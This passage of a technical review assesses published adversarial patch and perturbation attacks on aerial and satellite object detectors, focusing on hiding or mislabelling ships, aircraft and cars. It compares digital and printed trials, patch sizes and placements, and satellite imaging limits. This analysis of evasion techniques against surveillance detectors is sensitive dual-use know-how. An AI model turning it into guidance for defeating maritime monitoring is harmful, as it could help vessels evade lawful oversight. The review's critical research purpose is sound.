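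Liu, Ding and colleagues suggest that small networks extract too little detail for the method to matter. M may also have had more room for improvement, since the patch without augmentation reached only 42.0% on M, compared with 58.8% on N. One run per setting is too few to tell which explanation is right.

The patches transfer from one size of YOLOv5 to another. When they are tested on a detector they were not computed on, the lowest result is 27.0%, on M, which is still well above the 7.1% for noise. The target detector matters as much as the patch. Transferred patches never exceed 34.5% on M, whereas the patch computed on S with localized augmentation does as well on N (49.5%) as on S (49.3%). Some of the apparent transfer may only reflect how easy N is to fool.

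The largest gain in the table is the most doubtful number in the paper. The table shows localized augmentation raising the ASR of M's patch on N from 34.3% to 49.9%, a gain of 15.6 points, but the text gives the gain as 5.4 points, which would make the final ASR 39.7%. Averaged over the six transfer cases, the ASR is 36.8% without augmentation and 40.9% with localized augmentation, or 39.2% if the text is right. Augmenting the whole image gives 36.6%, so it has no average benefit. Localized augmentation probably helps transfer by between two and four points. No later or journal version with corrected figures appears to have been published as of October 2026.

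This was also an easy test of transfer, because the three detectors belong to one family, share most of their design and were trained on the same images. A maritime agency's detector might differ in architecture, training data, image resolution and the type of box it draws. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the 27% to 50% would remain given those differences.

### Patch size, position and number

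Liu, Ding and colleagues attribute their modest success rates to patches that are too small for the ships. But their software scaled the patch to each ship's bounding box, so longer ships received larger patches, and any limit on patch size came from the ratio of 0.12 they chose.

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), an older study on aircraft, compared two patch sizes. It examined whether a patch could replace the camouflage nets that armies drape over equipment, since large objects such as planes and vessels are hard to cover. The team was mainly from the Dutch research organisation TNO, with some members from the Dutch defence ministry. Mei and colleagues describe the study as the first work on patch attacks in drone surveillance.

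The team used the method of Thys and colleagues, but rotated the patch through a full 360 degrees during the optimisation. The resulting patches consist mostly of circular, symmetric shapes, which look much the same at every angle. The team computed the patches on about 2,200 image tiles with aeroplanes from DOTA and tested them on 850 others, with YOLOv2 as the detector. Each patch took about 30 hours to compute on a single graphics card.

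The experiments covered five patch arrangements, each with a noise patch of the same size as a control. For three of them, the paper reports average precision (AP) with both the adversarial patch and the noise patch.

| Arrangement | Side of patch relative to box | AP, noise (%) | AP, patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch on the aircraft | 0.2 | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Small patch on the aircraft | 0.1 | 94.0 | 37.8 |
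| Large patch beside the aircraft | 0.2 | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The large patch makes the aircraft almost undetectable. If the operator sets the threshold so that four in five reported boxes are correct, the detector finds none of them. But a noise patch of the same size lowers AP to about half, so much of the damage comes from covering the aircraft. The small patch, which takes up 1% of the box, hides fewer aircraft overall, but its pattern matters more. It lowers AP by 56 points more than noise does, compared with 47 for the large patch. In one example image with small patches, the detector gave most of the jets with noise patches a confidence between 0.45 and 0.78. With the computed patch, almost all fell to between 0.01 and 0.04.

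The paper on ships doesn't specify whether its ratio of 0.12 compares lengths or areas. If it compares areas, a ship 150 m long and 20 m wide that lies diagonally in the image would carry a square patch about 42 m wide, twice the width of the hull. If it compares lengths, the patch would be about 14 m wide and fit on the deck, which seems more likely. The ship patches would then be close in relative size to the small aircraft patch, and the results are also similar. On YOLOv5-M, AP for ships was 92.7% with noise and 38.5% with the patch, compared with 94.0% and 37.8% for aircraft.

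The match is partly luck, since the detectors and images were different. Still, it is no evidence that ships are unusually hard to hide, and the aircraft results suggest that a larger patch would hide more of them. Part of that gain would come simply from the patch covering more of the ship, and a 28 m panel is harder to put on a ship than a 14 m one.

An attacker also has to choose a size before computing the patch. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank the large patch to the size of the small one, it lowered AP by 23.6 points relative to noise, while a patch computed for the small size lowered it by 56.2. A pattern computed for a panel's size relative to one ship could therefore lose more than half its effect on a ship twice as long.

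Placing the patch next to the aircraft was much less effective than placing it on top, and the same may be true of a patterned raft alongside a ship. To make the patch less conspicuous to people and automatic defences, the team added a penalty for colourfulness to the loss, but the duller patch was far weaker than the colourful one. An attacker who has to fool both a network and an analyst would therefore have to accept a weaker effect on the network.

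Two smaller patches with about the same total area as the single small patch were no more effective. *Spatially Adaptive and Distillation-Enhanced Mini-Patch Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Object Detection* (2025) also uses several small patches, because a single large one is costly and awkward on big, irregular targets such as aircraft, oil tanks and ships. It attributes an earlier failure of multi-patch attacks to random placement. Its method combines a map of the areas the detector relies on in a clean image with a map of the areas where small changes most increase the detector's error, then places patches where the combined values cluster. It also computes a larger "teacher" patch at each location and trains the small patch to imitate its effect.

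With three small patches per object, the method reached an ASR of 88.3% against the smallest YOLOv5 on RSOD, another collection of overhead images. This supports the view that position matters, and Liu, Ding and colleagues name better positioning as their next step. But the experiments used only RSOD and MAR20, an aircraft dataset, and no ship dataset. The method also needs the detector's weights to choose patch positions, so it would help least against a detector the attacker cannot inspect.

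### Changes too faint to print

Two well-known 2023 studies that include ships among their targets report much stronger attacks. Both changed the pixels inside the objects' bounding boxes by amounts too small for a person to notice, rather than using a patch that someone could put on a deck. They also computed a new pattern for every image.

Sun and colleagues attacked four types of detector on samples of 2,000 test images each from DIOR and DOTA. DIOR has 23,463 images with 192,518 labelled objects, at resolutions from 0.5 to 30 m. The researchers describe their study as the first on patch attacks in optical remote sensing, although the aircraft study had appeared three years earlier. The claim depends on their definition of a "patch attack" as a faint change confined to certain regions. They call a visible pattern shared by all targets an "adversarial patch".

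Their attack combines two losses. One lowers the class scores. The other, the box-drifting loss, pushes the predicted boxes away from where they were on the clean image:

$$L_{\mathrm{BDL}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,\mathrm{IoU}(B_i,\hat B_j)$$

$N$ is the number of objects that the detector found in the clean image, $B_i$ is the original box of object $i$, and the $\hat B_j$ are the boxes predicted on the altered image. For each object, the loss uses only the predicted box that overlaps the original most. If there are three ships and their largest overlaps are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the loss is 1.2 divided by 3, or 0.4. The third ship no longer contributes, so the optimisation can focus on the ships that the detector still locates correctly.

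An attack on the class scores alone left FCOS, a one-stage detector, with a recall of 70.1%. Adding the older position loss, which drags boxes towards a distant point, lowered recall to 65.3%, and adding the box-drifting loss instead lowered it to 61.5%. On RetinaNet, also a one-stage detector, the older loss barely changed recall (61.9% to 61.8%), while the box-drifting loss lowered it to 58.0%. The table shows results for the full attack on DIOR, in per cent, with the smaller of two backbones for the first three detectors.

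| Detector | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked | Recall, clean | Recall, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 88.3 | 47.8 | 90.3 | 55.8 |
| FCOS | 87.3 | 47.0 | 91.3 | 61.5 |
| RetinaNet | 87.3 | 39.6 | 92.8 | 58.0 |
| YOLOv4 | 89.5 | 20.3 | 90.0 | 20.2 |

The attack altered about 6% of the pixels. YOLOv4 lost most of its detections, while the other three detectors still found more than half of the objects. On DOTA, YOLOv4's recall fell from 76.8% to 22.3% and RetinaNet's from 79.5% to 37.0%. Because the effect varied between detectors, the ship results, which come only from the YOLO family, may not apply to other detectors.

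The paper gives no separate results for ships, which may differ from the average over all 20 classes in DIOR. The method divides each object's box into a grid and attacks half of the cells, rounded down. In the main experiments, the grid for objects of up to 32 by 32 pixels has only one cell, so the formula gives zero cells to attack. Either the formula is inexact or the attack left these small objects unchanged. At 0.5 m per pixel, a boat 32 pixels long would measure about 16 m.

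*CamoNet* (2023) changes only the pixels inside the predicted boxes, adjusting them repeatedly to lower every box's confidence. Once the detector finds nothing, the method removes the changes that contribute least. On the DOTA validation images, the attack cut the AP of Faster R-CNN from 66.0% to 1.1%, RetinaNet from 60.5% to 0.7%, and RTMDet, a newer one-stage detector, from 64.4% to 0.0%. On a sample of 100 images, suppressing the boxes cut the AP of Faster R-CNN from 69.3% to 0.6%, while trying to make the detector mislabel objects cut it only to 21.2%. Combining the two aims was less effective than suppression alone.

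These strong white-box results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a detector the attacker cannot inspect. *CamoNet*'s attack was much weaker when its altered images were tested on a detector other than the one used to compute them. In the least effective combinations, AP fell by only 18.5 to 26.4 points, depending on the detector under attack. As in the study by Sun and colleagues, the scores cover all classes together, so the contribution of ships is unknown.

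The practical obstacle to such attacks is gaining access to the detector and its images. *CamoNet* adds its camouflage after the camera has recorded the image, and proposes doing so on storage servers or edge devices. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) explain in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* that the attacker needs the detector's weights to compute the pattern and access to the camera hardware or image stream to apply it. They consider such an attack unlikely to succeed against military systems with layered security, but think the consequences could be severe if it did.

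Their own pattern was universal, meaning that the same overlay was used for every frame. They computed it on video of vehicles at a distance of 1,500 m, and it still lowered the detector's mAP by a median of more than 95% at other distances. An intruder who controlled a satellite operator's image stream could attempt the same with ships, but that would involve a breach of computer security, and a crew could not do it with a printed panel.

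### Oriented-box, transformer and foundation-model detectors

The detectors in the ship experiment are no longer new, and the wider research on overhead patches still relies on similar ones. *The Vanishing Truth Patch* (2026) adapts its patch to the target's scale and tests it on YOLOv3 and two sizes of YOLOv5, using aircraft images from MAR20. *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection* also uses MAR20's aircraft images and reports an average ASR of 78.86% against YOLOv8 models, far above that of random noise. *ARMOR* (2026), which trains detectors to withstand patches, uses YOLOv3 and the more recent YOLOv11, with cars as the example target.

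As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of a patch against a ship detector that draws oriented boxes, uses a transformer or builds on a foundation model. Detectors and data for such tests are already available. *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* follows a series of oriented transformers from 2022 onwards, such as EMO2-DETR and OrientedFormer, and the HRSC2016 dataset has both upright and oriented labels.

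A test with oriented boxes would need a more careful definition of a successful attack. If a patch turned the predicted box for a ship 150 m long and 20 m wide by 15 degrees without moving its centre, the IoU with the correct box would drop to about 0.35. That counts as a miss under the usual threshold of 0.5, but an analyst would still see a box lying across the ship. Long, narrow ships are particularly prone to this, so a study that counted only IoU could overstate how many ships a patch had hidden. Reporting the share of ships with no box nearby would solve the problem.

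For transformers, the closest evidence on overhead images comes from *CamoNet*. One of its targets was a Faster R-CNN detector with a Swin backbone, a transformer that extracts features for the usual proposal stage. The detector's AP fell from 68.9% to 0.5%, so the transformer backbone offered no protection against an attacker who had the weights. However, the attack used a faint change computed for each image, and the part of the detector that produces the boxes was conventional. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a printed pattern would affect a detector whose candidate boxes interact with one another.

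Foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to many tasks. *REOBench* (2025) describes itself as the first study of their robustness in remote sensing, and notes that earlier work had examined only models built for a single task. Broader training might make a ship detector less dependent on the details that a patch exploits. But if many agencies built their detectors on the same public model, an attacker could download it and use it as a surrogate that shares most of its weights with the target. Both effects are conjecture until someone tests them on ships.

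### What pasting leaves out

Pasting patches into images is a good way to isolate their effect. The same ship can be tested in the same image without a patch, with noise and with the computed pattern, while nothing else changes. A trial at sea could hardly achieve this, because the light, the water and the satellite's angle differ from one pass to the next. The findings about occlusion, relative size and position depend on this control, and they are the most reliable results of the digital work.

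The absolute success rates are a less reliable guide to how patches would perform on real ships. Software inserts the patch after the sensor has recorded the scene, so haze, optics and the sensor don't alter the patch as they alter the deck around it. Random changes in contrast, brightness and noise only roughly imitate these effects. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024) tries to reduce this difference by matching the patch's appearance to the imaging conditions of the background, then tests the patch in rendered three-dimensional scenes, where the researchers can control the environment.

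Resolution also limits what we can conclude from the ship results. At 1 m per pixel, a 150 m ship carries a patch about 18 pixels wide if the ratio of 0.12 refers to length. The software therefore averages about 12 pixels of the original 64 by 64 pattern into each pixel of the image. The largest images in HRSC2016 shrink by another factor of 2.3 before they reach the detector, which leaves a patch 8 pixels wide. The patches evidently work with this little detail. At 10 m per pixel, though, the same patch would be less than two pixels wide, and the experiment offers no evidence that it would have any effect.

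Digital experiments may also differ from real attacks in the number of patches per image. In the aircraft study, the software put a patch on every annotated aeroplane, and the ship method likewise fits its patch to the labelled targets. A harbour image may therefore contain ten patched ships, while a real attacker might patch only one. Since a patch can influence predictions beyond the pixels it covers, the patches on neighbouring ships may help to hide each ship. Researchers could test this without new equipment by patching one ship at a time in the same images.

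The patch that works best when pasted into images may not work best when printed. In the comparison on cars that Shrestha and colleagues describe, the patch in the car's surroundings did better than the patch on the car in digital tests but worse in physical ones. The advantage of localized augmentation has been shown only with pasted patches and might not hold for printed ones.

*ARMOR* is more optimistic about overhead patches in general, arguing that they carry over easily from digital to physical use because views from above involve less occlusion and fewer changes of camera angle than views from the street. That is reasonable for the flat roof of a car, but a ship's deck has masts, cranes, hatches and containers. A digitally pasted patch covers these objects, whereas on a real ship they would stand above the panel and cast shadows on it. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch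 on an aircraft to work about as well as a pasted one but had not tried it, and Liu, Ding and colleagues also left printed patches on ships to future work.

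## Printed patches photographed from the air

Published trials of printed patches seen from above used cars, scale models of cars and model aircraft. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which an aircraft or satellite photographed a printed patch on a ship. The main evidence is the review by Shrestha and colleagues, who searched for papers up to 15 July 2026. None of the physical trials in their tables involved a ship. They could have missed one, because their search terms included "satellite" and "remote sensing" but no word for ships, and their tables cover only selected papers. A navy that ran such a trial might also keep it secret.

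### Cars with patches on and around them

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) carried out one of the first aerial demonstrations with real objects. They printed patches, placed them on or around cars and photographed the cars from above. In a street scene, the patches on the cars reduced the detector's objectness score to between 19.7% and 34.3% of its value without a patch. A car that normally scored 0.9 would then score between 0.18 and 0.31, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it, but one with a threshold of 0.25 might still find it.

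Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compared three patch placements for cars, using YOLOv3 as the detector, and found that the surrounding patch lost its advantage after printing. This is possibly because a real car shades part of a patch on the ground, whereas software lights the whole patch evenly. A patch around the car lowered the objectness score by 85.51% on average, and a patch to one side lowered it by 67.43%. The scores for the on-car patch span exactly the same range as those Du and colleagues reported for their street scene. The two studies may share data, so it would be unwise to treat them as independent confirmations.

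In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) rated how practical such attacks are, based on production cost, installation and operation. The on-car patch of Du and colleagues got the top score of 3, but the patch around the car got 0 because it limits the car's mobility. A patch around a ship would have the same problem, since a crew could lay panels on the quay beside a moored ship but could hardly keep them in place around a ship under way.

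Two other trials in the review used printed patches on scale models of cars. Cui and colleagues (2024) designed their patch for drone views from 10 to 30 m and warped it to fit the roof at each camera angle. Their digital attacks on YOLOv3 had ASRs of 38.50% and 20.83%, while the printed patch on the scale model reached 47.02%. Printing therefore doesn't always weaken an attack, although a scale model may be an easier target than a real car.

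The other method, EMA (2024), matches the patch's colours to its surroundings, which made the reduction in mAP at most two points smaller. Adhikari and colleagues had found that a duller patch was far weaker than a colourful one, so how much effectiveness a patch loses when it is made less conspicuous seems to depend on the method.

### How height affects pasted and printed patches

*Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* (2022) provides the most detailed evidence on height. The researchers photographed cars from 25 to 120 m with a small drone (DJI Mini 2). They pasted patches into the images, scaling them to the recorded height, and also tested printed patches. The table shows the ASR in per cent, using a confidence threshold of 0.5 for the pasted patches.

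| Height | YOLOv3, pasted | YOLOv3, printed | YOLOv5, pasted | YOLOv5, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–40 m | 96 | 45 | 49 | 44 |
| 45–60 m | 94 | 73 | 51 | 50 |
| 65–80 m | 95 | 60 | 57 | 50 |
| 85–100 m | 91 | 24 | 61 | 9 |
| 105–120 m | 87 | 12 | 82 | 0 |
| All heights | 93 | 43 | 60 | 30 |

The values for printed patches are probably fractions, although the paper labels them as percentages. It lists them as 0.45, 0.73 and so on. If these were percentages, the printed patch would have hidden fewer than one car in a hundred, about the rate at which YOLOv3 missed cars without any patch. The table above treats them as fractions.

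The fall from 96% to 87.26% that Shrestha and colleagues cite comes from the pasted patches. The percentages imply about 150 cars in each height band, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of nearly nine points. However, another table in the paper gives 89.17% instead of 87.26%.

Height had a much larger effect on the printed patches. Against YOLOv3, their ASR fell from 73% at 45–60 m to 12% at 105–120 m. Against YOLOv5, the pasted patch became more effective as the drone climbed, while the printed patch failed completely in the highest band, so the digital test alone would have predicted the wrong trend. The most likely reason is that the software resized the pasted patch cleanly, whereas the camera had to resolve the printed one through its lens, but the study doesn't separate the possible causes.

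The test of printed patches had no control with printed noise, although random patches pasted into the images hid fewer than 2% of the cars overall. The 1,470 to 1,840 patched cars counted in each band are probably repeated images of far fewer cars, so the results are less certain than they would be with that many separate cars.

The effect of height also depends on the pattern. The researchers pasted in a DPatch for comparison, and its ASR against YOLOv3 rose from 2% in the lowest band to 78% in the highest. The ASR of another baseline, labeled OBJ, fell from 97% to 64%. *EVD4UAV* (2024) introduced a set of drone images, taken from 50, 70 and 90 m, for testing such differences. It tried one white-box and two black-box patch attacks on three detectors and found that none worked reliably across altitudes.

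Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 also cut the pasted patch's overall ASR against YOLOv5 from 60% to 18%, but against YOLOv3 only from 93% to 81%. The patch had pushed many of YOLOv5's scores below 0.5 but not below 0.1, so with YOLOv5 an operator could recover most of the hidden cars by accepting more false alarms.

The same study shows how AP can exaggerate evasion. One pasted patch cut YOLOv5's AP from 99.1% to 2.83%, but its ASR at a threshold of 0.5 was only 13.5%. The patch hid few cars and mainly produced incorrect boxes. Precision fell to 4.77%, meaning more than nine in ten boxes were wrong, so an analyst would have noticed a problem with the image.

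### Patches on and beside aircraft

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) tested patches placed on aircraft and next to them against ten detectors. Their method, AP-PA, lowers the average objectness score of all detected aircraft instead of only the highest score. It scales each patch to the aircraft's area and, for patches next to the aircraft, also scales the distance between the two. They trained the detectors on DOTA and computed the patches on aircraft images from RSOD.

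The table shows the AP in per cent for seven of the ten detectors in the digital test. Each patch was tested on the detector it was computed on. The AP without a patch is 100% because each detector's own results on clean images are used as the correct answers, as in the work of Thys and colleagues.

| Detector | Noise on aircraft | Patch on aircraft | Patch beside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
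| YOLOv3 | 95.1 | 59.2 | 64.5 |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9 | 83.9 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6 | 73.9 | 62.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4 | 32.9 | 30.3 |
| SSD | 75.7 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1 | 73.6 | 57.9 |

The paper's abstract reports AP drops of up to 87.86% in white-box attacks and 85.48% in black-box attacks. Both figures match results on YOLOv2, the oldest YOLO version tested, measured against the noise patch. On the other nine detectors, the on-aircraft patch lowered AP by 11 to 51 points relative to the noise patch. The abstract's figures are therefore poor predictors of the effect on a newer detector.

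Even the white-box results don't show the strongest possible attack. YOLOv5n had an AP of 83.9% against the on-aircraft patch computed on YOLOv5n itself, but only 75.4% against one computed on YOLOv3, so the optimisation on YOLOv5n failed to find a stronger patch.

Patches beside the aircraft were more effective than patches on the aircraft against all five YOLOv5 networks, Faster R-CNN and Swin Transformer. Adhikari and colleagues had found the opposite with YOLOv2. The two studies differ in images, patch placement and loss, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Lian and colleagues ran no noise control for patches beside the aircraft, arguing that these patches don't cover the aircraft. A control would still have been useful, because any conspicuous object nearby might affect the detector. However, noise beside the aircraft had almost no effect in Adhikari and colleagues' study.

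The Swin results are also relevant to newer ship detectors because they involve a visible patch and a transformer backbone. The Swin detector was more resistant than most to patches on the aircraft, losing only 15 points relative to noise. With patches beside the aircraft, its AP was between 58% and 69%, whichever of the ten detectors the researchers had used to compute the patch.

The physical tests are much less informative than the digital ones. In the first test, the researchers photographed their patches and pasted the photographs onto targets in an existing aerial image. This captures the colour changes from the camera, but not the effects of distance or haze. Detection scores dropped sharply, and the detector missed some targets entirely. In the second test, they photographed model aircraft from several angles and distances. They report that the attack worked on most targets, but they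 give only examples and no overall success rate. The good results for patches beside aircraft therefore come almost entirely from digital tests, and the 2026 comparison on cars suggests that patches placed this way may lose more of their effect when printed.

### A full-size car in printed film

Tests on scale models don't show whether a pattern still works on a large object outdoors. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this by covering the full surface of a Peugeot 307 in printed film, which gives the attacker far more area than a patch. They turned the car to face north, south, east and west, and photographed it from all sides at two distances and from a rooftop about two storeys up. They then ran several common detectors on the images.

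The researchers found a measurable effect, but it was much weaker than in their digital tests. They attribute the weaker effect to changes in the pattern when it was transferred to the car, interference from the surroundings and the robustness of the detectors. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of being outdoors, because the pattern had already been altered in two ways. The researchers had computed it for a different car, so they cut it into regions and stretched them to fit the Peugeot. They had also designed it for scale models of about 1:24, and used a neural network to add detail when enlarging it. Either step could have made the pattern less effective before the car went outdoors.

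*Fully covered adversarial camouflage against remote sensing* reports more favorable results, with a "temporal attack success rate" of 84.5%. It also reports that its method beat earlier ones in digital and physical experiments. Full-coverage camouflage can apparently work well under some conditions, but the two studies use different patterns and measures, so their results can't be combined into one estimate.

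The Peugeot trial is a reason for caution about applying results from scale models to ships. A shipowner would have to enlarge a pattern much more than for a car and fit it around a hull or deck that may differ from the computer model. Covering a whole ship in film would also be a much bigger job than covering a single panel.

### What the review found about geometry and detectors

Shrestha and colleagues examined 107 papers on attacks and defences. Their main finding is that researchers treat a change of viewpoint mostly as a change of scale. This is reasonable when the camera looks straight down, as it does in most of the datasets, because the camera's height then mainly affects how large the target appears. It is less accurate when the camera views the target from the side, because different surfaces become visible and a flat patch looks compressed.

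Cui and colleagues come closest to modelling this geometry, but they always place the patch on the roof, whose corners they marked by hand. The review found no method that chooses the surface according to the camera's angle, and no attack that adjusts blur or other image degradation to that angle. Instead, the attacks draw these effects at random during expectation over transformation.

Researchers usually test full-surface camouflage in simulators, and the widest range of camera elevations that the review found was 0 to 50 degrees above the horizon. Satellites often look down more steeply than that. Although the camouflage is supposed to work from many viewpoints, the results provide little evidence about the view that matters most for a ship's deck.

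This is partly because most real aerial datasets don't record the camera's height, angle or lens properties, so researchers can't test these systematically. SeaDronesSee, a collection of drone images for search and rescue at sea, records heights from 5 to 260 m and camera pitch from horizontal to vertical. No attack in the review used it. It would be a good starting point for a maritime study, although pasting patches into its images would still be a digital test.

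Most attacks that the review compares assume white-box access. Many studies also test the patch only on the network weights they used to compute it. Physical trials are usually small and use a few hand-picked angles and distances. Studies often change the loss, the random transformations and the placement all at once, so readers can't tell which change helped.

Only 26 of the 107 papers use a specific detector architecture. YOLO versions appear in 21 of these, Faster R-CNN in 10, SSD in 3, Mask R-CNN in 1, and transformer-based or similar detectors in 4. These counts overlap because some papers test several detectors. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that YOLO is popular because its code is easy to obtain and its older versions have an objectness score that an attack can minimise directly. For a maritime agency that doesn't use YOLO, most of the published success rates are indirect evidence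 at best.

### From drones to satellites

A square patch covering 12% of the area of a ship 150 m long and 25 m wide would measure 0.12 × 150 × 25 = 450 m², slightly more than a basketball court. Each side would be about 21 m long, which is most of the deck's width.

| Ground sample distance | Width of patch, in pixels | Pixels on patch | Share of pixels at its edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 71 | 5,000 | 6% |
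| 0.5 m | 42 | 1,800 | 9% |
| 1.5 m | 14 | 200 | 27% |
| 3 m | 7 | 50 | 49% |
| 10 m | 2 | 4 or 5 | all |

Pixels at the edge of a patch usually mix its colours with those of the deck. At 0.5 m per pixel, this leaves most of the patch unaffected. At 3 m, about half of its pixels are mixed, and at 10 m all of them are. An attacker can't make up for this with a larger patch, because it would have to measure 126 m on each side to stay 42 pixels wide at 3 m per pixel.

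A coarse pattern can still be effective. Lian and colleagues compared patches of 50 by 50 and 150 by 150 pixels and found only small differences for most detectors. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tested camouflage on rendered cars at 12.5 cm per image pixel. Dividing the pattern into blocks about 15 cm wide, slightly larger than a pixel, lowered the success rate from 95.77% to 94.75% in the renderer they had used to compute the pattern, and from 70.02% to 63.83% in a more realistic one. Their success rate is a cautious measure because it subtracts the cars that the camouflage made detectable from those it hid.

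Coverage mattered more than fine detail. Leaving the windows and some other parts of the car uncovered reduced the success rate to 75.76% in the first renderer and 44.43% in the second. If this also holds for ships, how much of the deck the patch can cover is a bigger concern than the fine detail lost at 0.5 m per pixel.

The effect at 3 m per pixel is less clear. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues judged the on-car patches of Du and colleagues and of *EVD4UAV* too small to be effective in their images, where a patch 1 m wide would measure 8 pixels, about the same as the ship's patch at 3 m. However, some of the ship patches pasted by Liu, Ding and colleagues were probably about this size, so 7 pixels may be enough for some effect. At 10 m per pixel, hardly any pattern is left.

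Several other effects would change how a printed patch looks in a satellite image. No published trial appears to have measured them for a patch on a ship, so what follows is inference from how satellite cameras and ships work.

Sensor blur spreads the light from each point over neighbouring pixels, so the mixed border is wider than the table suggests and colours inside the patch run together. Many satellites record colour more coarsely than brightness, often with pixels four times as wide, and the two are combined afterwards. In an image sharpened to 0.5 m, the colour might have a resolution of only 2 m, or about 10 pixels across the patch. A design that relies on contrasts between light and dark should survive this better than one that relies on contrasts between colours of similar brightness.

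Haze adds stray light and reduces contrast. If it lets 70% of the light through, a contrast of 0.8 between two parts of the patch falls to 0.56. Image processing can restore some of the lost contrast, and the attacker can include contrast reduction among the random changes applied during optimisation. Haze also makes the ship itself harder to detect, so overall it could either help or hinder evasion.

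Some satellites also record near-infrared light. Inks that look different in visible light may look alike in near-infrared, so a detector that uses this band might receive little of the intended pattern. Shrestha and colleagues describe a dual pattern by Li and Hao that attacks visible and infrared detectors together, using a film that is transparent in visible light and reflects infrared. It cut mAP by more than 75% in ground-level tests. An attacker can therefore control two bands at once, but this attack needed a special material, and a satellite's bands differ from those of the cameras in the tests.

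When the satellite views the ship at an angle, the deck appears shorter in the direction of view. At 30 degrees from the vertical, a 21 m patch looks about 18 m long. Tall structures are a greater problem than this slight shortening. At the same angle, a bridge 20 m high would hide up to 12 m of the deck behind it, and with the sun 45 degrees above the horizon it would also cast a 20 m shadow. The bridge and its shadow could therefore obscure different parts of the pattern, and these parts would change from one pass to the next.

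Deck equipment and cargo limit where the patch can go. Few working ships have a clear square of deck 21 m wide. Tankers have pipes along the deck, bulk carriers have hatches that must open, and container ships carry cargo on top. The crew could divide the pattern among several smaller panels, but splitting the patch brought no gain in Adhikari and colleagues' aircraft tests.

After installation, sunlight would fade the ink, and salt, rust and soot would stain the patch. A wet surface can also reflect the sun and turn part of the patch white. Di and colleagues used matte film on their car to reduce such reflections, but that film didn't have to stay clean through months at sea. The printability term in the optimisation only accounts for the colours of a fresh print, so the attacker would also have to account for faded colours or regularly replace 450 m² of film.

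## Making a detector name the wrong kind of ship

The ship detectors that Liu, Ding and colleagues attacked have only one class, so a patch could hide a ship from them but not change its label. Many users of satellite images also want to know what kind of ship is in the image. For them, mislabelling a warship as a cargo vessel may be a worse error than missing it, because every ship still appears to be accounted for.

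As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a patch meant to change a ship's predicted class on an overhead dataset that distinguishes types of ship. The closest evidence comes from tests of faint changes to overhead images and of patches on ships viewed from the sea or shore.

### From one class to many

A single-class detector can miss a ship or report one that isn't there, but it has no other label to switch to.

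*FGSD* (2020) is a dataset of satellite images containing 5,634 ships, each labelled at three levels. The top level has a single class, ship. The second divides ships into warships, carriers, submarines and civil ships, and the third divides them into 43 types. A detector trained to distinguish these types computes 43 scores for each box and reports the type with the highest score.

The table shows three of these scores for one warship, with a confidence threshold of 0.25. The numbers are invented.

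| Attack | Warship | Supply ship | Cargo ship | Detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.05 | warship |
| Evasion | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.05 | nothing |
| Any wrong class | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.06 | supply ship |
| "Cargo ship" only | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.60 | cargo ship |

A patch can hide a ship just by lowering scores, but to change the ship's label it must also leave another class above the threshold. In YOLOv2, lowering one class probability raises the others, which partly achieves this. Newer YOLO versions score each class independently, so a patch that lowers the warship score may hide the ship instead of relabeling it. In that case, an attacker who wants a different label must also raise that label's score.

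What counts as a success also depends on how specific the labels are. If a patch makes the detector label a destroyer as a cruiser, the attack succeeds in a test with 43 ship types, even though the detector has still correctly identified a warship. A high success rate in such a test could therefore consist largely of confusions that are useless to a navy.

### Any wrong class or a chosen one

Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker was a targeted attack because they chose in advance which wrong class the classifier should output, and they could have computed a sticker for any other class.

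In *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish targeted from untargeted attacks by how they change the logits, the raw class scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. An untargeted attack lowers the logit of the true class, while a targeted attack usually raises the logit of the chosen class. Suppose the logits for a warship are 6 for "warship", 4 for "supply ship" and 1 for "cargo ship", which gives probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 1%. An untargeted attack can change the label to "supply ship" by lowering the "warship" logit by slightly more than 2. To change the label to "cargo ship" without altering the other two logits, a targeted attack has to raise the "cargo ship" logit by more than 5.

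Using the logit itself as the loss also avoids a weak gradient, just as using the score before the sigmoid does in an attack on a detector. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, changes with the true-class logit at a rate of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class, so its gradient nearly vanishes when the classifier is very confident in that class.

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on FGSCR-42, which contains 7,776 overhead images, mostly from Google Earth, of 42 categories of military and civilian ship. They trained six classifiers and attacked only images that all six had classified correctly. The ASR reached 100% when the surrogate and the target were different versions of the same architecture. Their method beat the best earlier one by an average of 8.84 percentage points across the black-box tests.

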